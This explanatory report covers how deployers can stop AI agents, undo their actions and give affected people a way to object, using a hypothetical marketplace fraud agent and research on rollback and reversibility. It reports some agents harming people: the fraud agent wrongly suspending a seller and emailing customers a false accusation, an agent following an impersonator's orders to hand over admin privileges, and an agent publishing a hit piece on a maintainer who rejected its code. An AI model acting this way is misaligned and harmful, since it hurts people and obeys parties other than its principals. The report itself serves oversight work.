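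A model provider can stop answering an agent's requests, and a cloud company can shut down the server that runs the agent's program. Both measures are imprecise. The provider may not know which of the marketplace's requests concern the seller, and the marketplace could restart the program on another company's server.

A stop of this kind can affect more users than it targets. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter to block the security bypass that the government had pointed to. The order was an export-control measure, and Perez notes that the government never published it or stated its legal basis.

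Courts and agencies can act against companies that would not stop an agent voluntarily, but they are usually slow. Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority that finds a non-compliant system to be a risk can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The fraud agent could suspend many more sellers in that time.

### Emergency stops and temporary interventions

An emergency stop ends the process, and somebody has to decide whether to restart it. A temporary intervention changes an automated system's behaviour for a limited time, after which the system resumes. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a self-parking car. The driver might pause it while children pass, steer it around a tree, or make it turn earlier for this one manoeuvre. The car then goes back to parking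 itself, so the driver cannot forget to switch the automation back on.

Herrmann extends the idea to decisions about individual cases. A person can reject a decision until new information arrives, change it, or adjust a threshold for that case alone. The marketplace employee could hold the seller's cancellations for an hour while a colleague looks at her orders. The agent could keep working on other sellers' orders. This disrupts the marketplace much less than shutting down all fraud checks, so employees can use it when they are only moderately suspicious.

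Bengio and colleagues report a similar move away from a choice between running an agent and stopping it. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes a "containment ladder" that first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts it off from sensitive resources and, in critical cases, shuts it down permanently. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets a user redirect the work without ending it.

An abrupt halt can do harm. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in a set order. Standards for industrial machinery also distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.

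Suppose the fraud agent cancels orders and refunds customers as separate steps. An employee kills the process after 25 cancellations and 10 refunds, leaving 15 customers with neither their goods nor their money. With a controlled stop, the agent would start no new cancellations, complete the 15 outstanding refunds and then shut down. It could also give the employee a list of unfinished work, which would matter if the cancellations turned out to be wrong.

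A controlled stop takes longer, however, and relies on the agent's software behaving properly while it shuts down. If an attacker has taken over the agent, the employee should cut its access immediately and deal with the missing refunds afterwards. A deployer needs both kinds of stop and must decide in advance which steps the agent may finish. Neither kind undoes what the agent has already done, even when it works perfectly.

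### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harms and near misses involving AI. He took the May 2026 version, with 1,480 incidents, and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400. For each incident, each model received a summary and up to eight reports, and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

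In 972 of these cases, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it posted racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms, cloud companies and similar providers made another 34. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff built into the system.

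Perez also examined why nothing had stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, no stop was available. In 506 of these, the technical means existed, but nobody had clear legal or institutional authority to use them or require their use. In the other 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology. Perez found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

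The pattern was different for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with limited supervision. This definition includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents. The last two columns of the table cover the 632 incidents in which something was missing.

| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
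|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 17.6% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 22.9% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 31.7% | 5 | 30 |

People stopped agentic systems most often, although these were also the systems most likely to lack the technology for a stop. The two findings are compatible because they concern different incidents. Of the 120 agentic incidents, 38 ended in a stop. Among the other 82, technology was missing in 30 and authority in 5. Perez's totals imply that in the remaining 47, a stop was available but nobody used it. Unused stops were therefore more common than missing ones, although Perez's rules for settling disagreements between the coders favoured the "available but not used" category.

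Perez does not claim to know why stops become more common as autonomy increases. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may pose greater risks. Another possible reason is that a self-driving car has an identifiable operator and often needs a permit. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, for example, but no single official can withdraw a deepfake that has spread across several platforms. The type of harm does not explain the trend, because after Perez adjusted for it, the odds of a stop were still about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones.

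These results are weak evidence about software agents like the marketplace's. Of the 120 agentic incidents, 81 involved physical harm. Of the 30 in which technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. Half of the incidents in the database date from 2024 or earlier, before companies used agents widely.

The coding is also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91 per cent of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80 per cent and on feasibility in 60 per cent. Some agreement would happen by chance, especially when most incidents have the same answer. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

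κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three values were modest, at 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Perez also reviewed 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed 5 of them.

The finding that most systems went unstopped holds up well. The system went unstopped in 82.6 per cent of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. The finding about missing legal authority is weaker, because Perez told the models to code deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases, and many of those would count as technical gaps if the real obstacle is that such content is hard to detect. The rule affects the agentic result of 30 out of 35 less, but that result depends on the models' judgements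 of autonomy, which were among the least reliable. Perez also had not planned that comparison in advance.

Stops are also hard to distinguish from late reactions. Perez counts Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018 as a stop. He does not count a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots off patrol within days of one hitting a child, because the harm was already over.

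A bigger problem is that incident databases mostly record failures. If an employee rejects the seller's suspension at an approval prompt, no journalist will write about it. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes harms that became public. To estimate how likely its own stop is to work, a deployer would also need records of successful stops.

### What do laws and standards require?

The AI Act is one of the few laws that require a way to stop an AI system while it is running. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to intervene or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

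The Act does not define a safe state. Perez points out that it also does not specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need or when the system may restart. The provider builds the stop and the deployer assigns people to use it, but no public authority has the power to use it. Article 26(5) separately requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed. The deployer makes that judgement itself, often with little information about the model beyond what the provider supplies.

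Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to the uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives August 2028 as the date for other high-risk systems. Article 14 may never apply to the fraud agent, since suspending a seller is not clearly one of the listed uses.

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Most of these requirements target a service or its use. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who modifies a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but other customers can keep using the system.

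Only the AI Act, one of the Korean laws and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a running system. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. None of the 40 documents provides for a halt at several sites at once, although stopping an agent that runs across several companies' systems may require one.

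The survey excludes laws about existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so it understates officials' powers. Under ordinary contract or consumer law, a court could still order the marketplace to stop using its agent. But the order would probably come months after the seller lost her customers.

The Singapore Consensus is not binding, but its principle of interruptibility is more demanding than Article 14. Bengio and colleagues define it as human operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Developers should build these controls outside the agent's reasoning process. Deployers should decide what triggers an intervention and match the response to the severity of the problem. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for reversing the agent's effects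 where necessary.

This division of labour fits agents better than a single stop button because it covers effects outside the model. But the evidence for it is mainly published policies and designs, rather than tests of whether the controls work. Bengio and colleagues also list open problems, including how to retire an agent safely by revoking its credentials, ending its subagents and background tasks, and preserving the records that auditors need.

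### What does a person need in order to intervene?

A working stop is of little use if the person responsible cannot use it well. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer must understand when to act and have enough control to change the outcome. They add that this depends on training, the information the system provides, and the time and responsibilities the organisation assigns. The marketplace employee therefore needs to know when to intervene and have the skill, the authority and a feasible way to do so.

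Awareness means noticing the problem in time. People become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, and the fraud agent may be right in most cases. Even an obvious danger may not prompt anyone to act. Perez describes how, in February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, somebody used the stop button within about two minutes. Two incidents are not enough to prove that the campaign worked, but reminders and practice take little effort.

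The employee also needs the skill to tell a fraudster from an honest seller with a sudden rush of orders. People tend to accept a machine's wrong output (automation bias) and sometimes override its correct output (algorithm aversion). Skill alone may not be enough. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to a 2017 study that Perez cites, pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of such cases. Pilots are highly trained and have full authority to act, so the figure suggests that people also need to feel that stopping is normal and expected.

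The authority to stop an agent should belong to someone who is present when the problem appears. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. A deployer could divide authority over an agent in the same way.

The system also has to check that the person giving the order is authorized to do so. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

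Finally, the employee needs an action that is fast enough and does not cause worse harm. If the only button stops fraud checks across the marketplace, pressing it to help one seller could let real fraudsters through, so the employee may reasonably hesitate. A button that holds one seller's case for an hour is much easier to use.

When any of these conditions is missing, human oversight can give a false impression of control. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that the policies made the algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people could not perform. The overseer may also take the blame for failures they had no power to prevent, a role that researchers call a "liability sponge".

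The seller is likely to notice the error before anyone else, but she has no way to stop the agent. Perez contrasts AI rules with those for escalators and trains, which allow ordinary passengers to raise the alarm or stop the machine. The marketplace could let each suspended seller request one short hold on cancellations and customer emails while an employee reviews the case. The account would stay suspended during the hold, which would limit what a fraudster could gain from the delay. Letting every suspended seller switch off the fraud checks would be unsafe, because fraudsters would do so too.

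## Which agent actions can be undone?

Stopping an agent limits further harm, but someone still has to deal with what it has already done. In the seller's case, the agent may have suspended her account, cancelled 40 orders and emailed the 40 customers before anyone stops it.

Engineers can prepare for mistakes like this by saving the earlier state, delaying an action's effects until someone has checked them, or writing a second action that offsets the first. Database researchers worked out the basic methods decades ago, but agent researchers have given them less attention. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions, though they do not claim the collection is complete. Most of the effort in those works went into storing and retrieving that information, and they call rollback "the rarest capability".

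### Saving the earlier state

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. If the marketplace copies its database at midnight and the agent suspends the seller at 2 a.m., an engineer can restore the midnight copy, but this would also erase the records of every sale other sellers have made since midnight. A version history keeps each change to each record, so the engineer can find the seller's previous status and restore only that.

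*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. The checkpoint contains the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's context, the text the model works from. The two have to match, because if only the files were restored, the model would carry on as though its later edits still existed. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short summary of what went wrong. The system restores the files and context, adds the summary, and lets the agent try again.

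Zhuang and colleagues tested this with two OpenAI models on 82 long engineering tasks. Agents that could rewind completed more tasks than agents that kept going, restarted, or had each action checked for safety. But AgentRewind restores only the workspace. According to Zhuang and colleagues, network requests and calls to external services "cannot be undone". If the fraud agent rewound to a point before the suspension, its notes would revert but the seller's account would stay suspended. Unless the summary mentioned the suspension, the model would continue with no record of having suspended the account.

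A saved copy can also leave out things that matter. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared ways of recovering from five scripted agent failures, over 15 trials. Git, the version-history tool most programmers use, left a median of 73 file differences after an ordinary restore, and the agent's work could not resume properly in any trial. Git's restore command ignores files that Git isn't tracking. A more thorough cleanup removed the leftovers, but 3 of the 15 trials still failed because Git did not restore the files' access permissions. Chen and colleagues' own system, Cordon, left no differences and passed all 15 trials.

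### Holding effects back until the end

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. In a bank transfer, for example, one change takes $100 from the sender's account and another adds it to the recipient's. If the system crashes between them, the database discards the incomplete transfer. The changes become permanent only when the transaction "commits", so anyone who spots a problem before then can cancel the changes without repairing anything.

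Cordon applies this idea to an agent's whole task. It intercepts each tool call and sends changes to local files into a shadow copy, which the agent can see but others cannot. It holds messages and other outward actions in an "effect outbox". Cordon also records which information led to which action. At the end of the task, it checks all the changes and actions together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the deployer's policies. If everything passes, it applies the file changes and releases the outward actions. Otherwise, it discards them all.

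Checking all the steps together can catch problems that no single step would reveal. Each of the 40 cancellations might look routine, but a policy could require a person to review any task that cancels more than 20 orders at once. Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows with harmful combinations of steps, such as reading a password and later sending out text derived from it. Without protection, the agent caused harm in all 45. Versions of existing defences prevented the harm in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The workflows covered the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so it may do less well against other risks.

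Delaying an agent's actions has drawbacks. When people approved every risky transaction, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. A single check at the end doesn't work for some tasks, because the agent needs a customer's reply before it can decide what to do next. And while a suspension waits in the outbox, a real fraudster can keep selling.

Cordon's check might not help the seller either, because suspending an apparent fraudster breaks no rule, even though the agent has misunderstood why her orders jumped. A delay helps only if she or an employee spots the error in time. Once Cordon releases an email, it can only keep a record for an audit or a later correction. Its guarantees do not cover tools whose effects it cannot observe.

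### Compensating for effects already released

Some work takes too long to hold back. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, considered database transactions that last for hours or days. If each one locked every record it used until it finished, everyone else would have to wait. They proposed splitting such a transaction into shorter ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction, *C*, for each step that may need one. The database then guarantees one of two sequences:

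*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

In what programmers now call the saga pattern, either every step succeeds or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. If a traveller needs seats on five flights and the system fails after booking three, it cancels the third, then the second, then the first.

Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a compensating transaction as undoing an action's meaning without necessarily returning the database to its earlier state. Suppose a flight has 50 reservations and the traveller's booking makes it 51. Another passenger then books, making it 52. If the traveller's trip falls through, the compensating transaction should subtract one, leaving 51. Writing back the original 50 would erase the other passenger from the count.

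They also allow for recovering from a failure by completing the missing steps instead of cancelling the finished ones. For example, a controlled stop can let the fraud agent finish its outstanding refunds.

Unlike a programmer writing a saga, an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) therefore has language models write the compensating actions, which a separate validation agent then checks. It also records which actions depend on which others. If an airline cancels a flight, the system can cancel the hotel booking that depended on it without touching unrelated bookings.

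Having models write and check the compensations saves programmers a lot of work, but one model can write a bad compensation and the validating model can miss it. Chang and Geng describe a rollback as returning the system to its original state. Compensation often can't do this, because SagaLLM can't undo anything an airline or hotel refuses to reverse. For example, a hotel may keep the deposit.

Compensating for actions in strict reverse order may also not work. The marketplace would email a correction to the customers, then recreate their orders, then reactivate the seller's account. It may be impossible to recreate orders for a suspended seller, and the emails would announce something that had not happened yet. The marketplace should reactivate the account first and then ask customers whether they still want the goods. A record of dependencies like SagaLLM's could help it work out the right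 order.

### Retrying without doing the action twice

Suppose the agent asks a payment service to refund a customer $30. The service sends the money, but its confirmation gets lost, and the agent sees only an error. If the agent tries again, the customer may get $60. If it gives up and the payment had failed, the customer gets nothing.

An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from causing a second payment, but only if the service checks the key. The agent attaches the key, a unique label, to the request, and the service stores it with the result. If a request with the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

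*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle faults in 36 workflows across eight areas, including payments, messaging and cloud computing. The main study used 12 of these workflows and ran each task in pairs. In one run everything worked, and in the other an action succeeded but its confirmation never arrived. Sah and colleagues checked the final state and a log of every outside effect, so an agent that finished the task but charged a customer twice would fail.

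Some agents could not do the task even without a fault, which says nothing about their ability to recover. Sah and colleagues therefore calculated a conditional recovery rate. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeded in the normal run of pair *i*, and let *F*ᵢ be 1 if it succeeded in the run with the fault:

conditional recovery rate = Σ*C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / Σ*C*ᵢ

The agents succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs (83.5 per cent). In 1,124 of those 2,406 cases, they also succeeded in the paired run with a fault, a recovery rate of 46.7 per cent across three recovery methods combined. The simplest method, naive retry, repeats a failed call up to three times, and it caused duplicate effects in 53.3 per cent of trials.

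The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Sah and colleagues then repeated it with two newer commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2:

| Model | Success without a fault | Recovery, naive retry | Duplicate effects, naive retry | Recovery, idempotency keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama models, combined | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 53.5% |
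| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 65.6% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 51.3% | 33.1% |

The newer models did not recover better and may have done worse, but the estimates are imprecise because there were only 12 workflows. For example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Gemini's recovery rate under naive retry runs from about 3 to 44 per cent.

Keys appeared to help only modestly in the main study because just 3 of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised them. In those three, agents with keys always recovered and never caused duplicates. When Sah and colleagues added key support to all 12 services, the newer models' recovery rate rose to 97.2 per cent, with no duplicates. This suggests improving the services would prevent more double refunds than improving the model.

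Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. On four workflows, the newer models recovered about 77 per cent of the time if the fault came before anything had changed. If it came halfway through a change, neither naive retry nor keys ever worked, but checking what had happened and then retrying raised recovery to 26 per cent. The same check raised recovery to 75 per cent when the fault came after the change was complete. In one workflow, a leftover lock file blocked the repair even after the check.

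UndoBench measures recovery from technical faults, not reversal at an affected person's request. In every test, the task is legitimate and the agent has to finish it. In the seller's case, the agent finished its task without any fault, but the task itself was wrong. An agent could score 100 per cent on UndoBench even if its marketplace had no way to reverse a suspension. The results are still relevant to how safely an agent would carry out a reversal once ordered, since restoring 40 orders involves many calls that could fail or repeat.

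### Classes of reversibility

Before letting an agent act, a deployer needs to know which of the agent's actions it can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, from R0 to R4. The last column of the table applies them to the marketplace.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule for the agent | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | Reading the seller's order history |
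| R1: restorable | Someone can put back the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Editing an internal note that has a saved copy |
| R2: compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Cancelling an order that the marketplace can recreate |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the action changes someone's access | Ask every time | Suspending the seller |
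| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation | Emailing the customers |

The suspension is in R3, even though an employee can reverse it with one command, because the scheme puts all changes to access in this class. Under the suggested rules, the fraud agent would have had to ask before suspending the seller, cancelling an order or sending an email.

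Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the others. The second depends on who is trying to undo the action, since an employee may be able to reactivate the seller's account but the seller cannot. The account fails the third condition as soon as a customer finds her shop closed.

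Emails show how hard it is to draw these boundaries. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to outsiders in R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the recipient may already have read it. But if an action triggers a notification as a side effect, they classify it by how easily someone can reverse the main change. Cancelling an order could therefore be R2 even if it sends the customer an automatic email, while an agent that sends the same email itself takes an R4 action.

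Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the setting. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in their Safari test. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers. A label based only on the tool's name, such as "close tab", would miss these differences.

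They also compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools:

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1: restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2: compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3: hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4: irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 (57 per cent) are in R4. These figures describe the tools available, not how often agents use them.

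The labels are uncertain drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. Sufi, a coauthor, checked them by reviewing 150 tools and rating 148. These ratings matched the registry on 75 tools, or 50.7 per cent. For 139 of the tools, Sufi approved ratings that an AI had proposed, often many at a time. The match rate therefore does not measure the registry's accuracy or agreement between independent reviewers.

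Of the 73 ratings that differed, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class than the registry had. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry had labelled R1, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating. One source of disagreement was whether to assume that an outsider might see the change. Deployers should probably test an "exactly restorable" label before relying on it.

The protocol lets developers label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and for 118 of them the result differed from the registry. The protocol has no label for compensation, so a refundable payment and a permanent deletion can get the same label.

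A graded score is another option. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for a sequence of steps that would undo an action before the agent takes it. Each step gets a score from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible), using rules that a person has written for each tool. The sequence as a whole gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in the sequence π

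If the steps score 0.95, 0.7 and 0, the total is 0. In the main experiment, POLAR blocked any action that scored below 0.8.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three industries. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Four weaker models did better on airline tasks, where a wrong booking can be hard to reverse, but five of the six did worse in retail. Blocking everything that is hard to undo also blocks legitimate requests. The task scores do not measure how much harm the blocks prevented.

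### When undoing one change destroys another

Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example shows the danger of restoring an old value after other people have made changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested the same problem with files. An agent edited a file, then a colleague edited it, and the researchers tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. The first restored the whole original file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the original, the agent's version and the current version to find the agent's changes and remove only those.

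| Colleague's later edit | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No change, left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | No change, left for a person | No change, left for a person |

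Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file. Restoring the whole file brought back the original perfectly but erased any work the colleague had done.

Databases had the same problem. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also erased the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the starting and ending states would have counted this as a success. In Git, a command to go back one saved version removed a colleague's newer version from the project's history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk. Rollback tests therefore need to check both that the agent's effect is gone and that later legitimate work remains.

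Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests to probe particular weaknesses, so the results do not show how often rollback destroys work in practice. The tests also used only sequential edits, and simultaneous edits would be harder to handle.

Rolling back a contested decision is especially risky because the longer an appeal takes, the more later changes the rollback could overwrite. Suppose the agent suspends the seller on Monday and she updates her bank details on Tuesday. Her appeal succeeds two weeks later, and an engineer restores Monday's copy of her account from before the suspension. The account is active again, but her earnings now go to her old bank account. The engineer should have changed only the suspension status.

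### The reversibility ratio

A deployer might also want one number for how reversible a task is. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide actions into four classes. Actions in class I change nothing in the outside world, such as reading a file. Those in R have an exact inverse, those in K allow compensation, and those in X are irreversible. The reversibility ratio of a task *T* is the share of its available tools that belong to I or R:

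ρ(*T*) = (number of tools in I or R) / (total number of tools)

Suppose the fraud agent has six tools:

| Tool | Class |
|---|---|
| Read order history | I |
| Read fraud policy | I |
| Add or remove an internal note | R |
| Suspend or reactivate an account | R |
| Cancel an order | K |
| Email a customer | K |

The ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. Zhai and colleagues count an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi would put it in their least reversible class. The ratio is the same either way because it treats both classes alike.

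The deployer can calculate the ratio before the agent starts work, but the ratio does not reflect how often the agent uses each tool. In the seller's case, the agent might use each of the first four tools once, then cancel 40 orders and send 40 emails. Only 4 of its 84 actions, or about 5 per cent, would then be in I or R. The ratio is also easy to inflate. Adding three more read-only tools would raise it from 0.67 to 0.78 (7/9) without making any action easier to undo.

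Zhai and colleagues go further and claim that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are costly or impossible to reverse. This does not follow from the definition unless the agent uses its tools about equally often. With ρ = 0.67, the formula predicts an average of at least 66 such actions in a run of 200 steps, but an agent that spends 197 of those steps reading records or drafting text would take at most three.

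Their experiments support the basic idea that less reversible tasks are harder to correct. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, the user changed the instructions just after the agent took an action that was hard to reverse. Their method goes back to just before the earliest such action that conflicts with the new instructions, and keeps all the work before that point. A separate model scored the results from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.70 when the ratio was 1 and 2.92 when it was 0.25.

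Across all the tasks, this method scored 3.07, close to the 3.17 from undoing everything and starting again. But it discarded 0.8 steps of completed work per run, compared with 11.4 for a full restart. After a successful appeal, the marketplace could similarly reverse the actions that depended on the false fraud finding and keep the rest of the agent's work from that night.

### What the marketplace can restore

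The seller's three problems need different treatment:

| Agent's action | What the marketplace can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended the account | Reactivate it and keep any later changes | Lost sales, and customers who found the shop closed |
| Cancelled 40 orders | Recreate the orders that customers still want, at the original price | Late deliveries, and customers who bought elsewhere |
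| Emailed 40 customers | Send a correction | Customers who believed the first email or never read the second |

If 24 customers accept a recreated order and 16 have bought elsewhere, the seller loses 16 sales at $30 each, or $480. The marketplace could pay her this amount, and the law might require it to, but money would not bring back customers who now distrust her. Her losses also grow while she waits for a correction. An immediate one might save most of the orders, while one sent two weeks later might save very few.

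As Zhai and colleagues point out, a better model cannot unsend an email, so reducing this harm means changing the tools or the order of the steps. The marketplace could replace the "cancel order" tool with one that puts an order on hold, which an employee could release without asking the customer to buy again. The agent could also wait an hour before emailing customers, so that someone could cancel the emails. But the customers of a real fraudster would then find out an hour later.

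## How does an affected person find a way to object?

The marketplace can reactivate the seller's account and recreate her orders, but somebody has to ask it to. The seller at least has an account, a contract and a support page. A person who is neither a user of the agent nor a customer of the company running it may have none of these.

Take the blogger whose recommendation caused the jump in orders. Suppose the fraud agent's emails tell the 40 customers that the orders came from a fake review, and name his blog. The accusation is false and could cost him readers, but he has no marketplace account. To get it corrected, he has to complete six steps:

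| Step | How it can fail for the blogger |
|---|---|
| Learn that an agent acted | The agent emailed the customers, not him. If a reader forwards him the email, it looks like an employee's work. |
| Identify the action and the organisation responsible | The email carries a customer's order number, and the support desk will not discuss that order with him. |
| Find a forum | The appeal form sits behind a login. |
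| Show standing, meaning the right to bring a challenge | Sellers can appeal against suspensions and buyers can dispute orders, but he is neither. |
| File in time | The deadline is 30 days after the action, and the reader forwards the email on day 26. |
| Obtain the evidence | The log of what the agent read about his blog also contains other people's data, so the marketplace refuses to share it. |

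He must complete all six steps, so if 80 per cent of people got past each one, only about 26 per cent would complete them all (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Most of the legal duties to give notice would not help him, because they protect the person a decision is about.

### A maintainer and an anonymous agent

A dispute in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to find out who is responsible. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent with an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it. Willison (2026) reported on 12 February that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and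 had set this task aside for beginners.

Shambaugh recognised the author as an agent, partly because he had been following OpenClaw, the software it ran on. The agent's account gave only a pseudonym, "MJ Rathbun". He publicly asked the operator to come forward and prove control of the agent by posting a secret key from one of its accounts. A reader showed him how to extract the agent's GitHub activity records. Shambaugh found that it had published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggested that it was running by itself but did not help identify its operator.

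The operator came forward anonymously six days after the post. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

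Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an agent. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6893* (2026) also uses the word "allegedly" in the incident title. The evidence that could settle the question is probably gone. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the agent's GitHub profile stated that the operator had deleted its virtual machine and server. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record.

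Shambaugh had no identifiable operator to complain to, so he made his case on his blog. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The agent later published an apology but left the original post up.

Shambaugh got much further with an organisation he could name. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about the dispute containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. He complained publicly, and within days the site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh cites this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew who had made the mistake and could put pressure on them.

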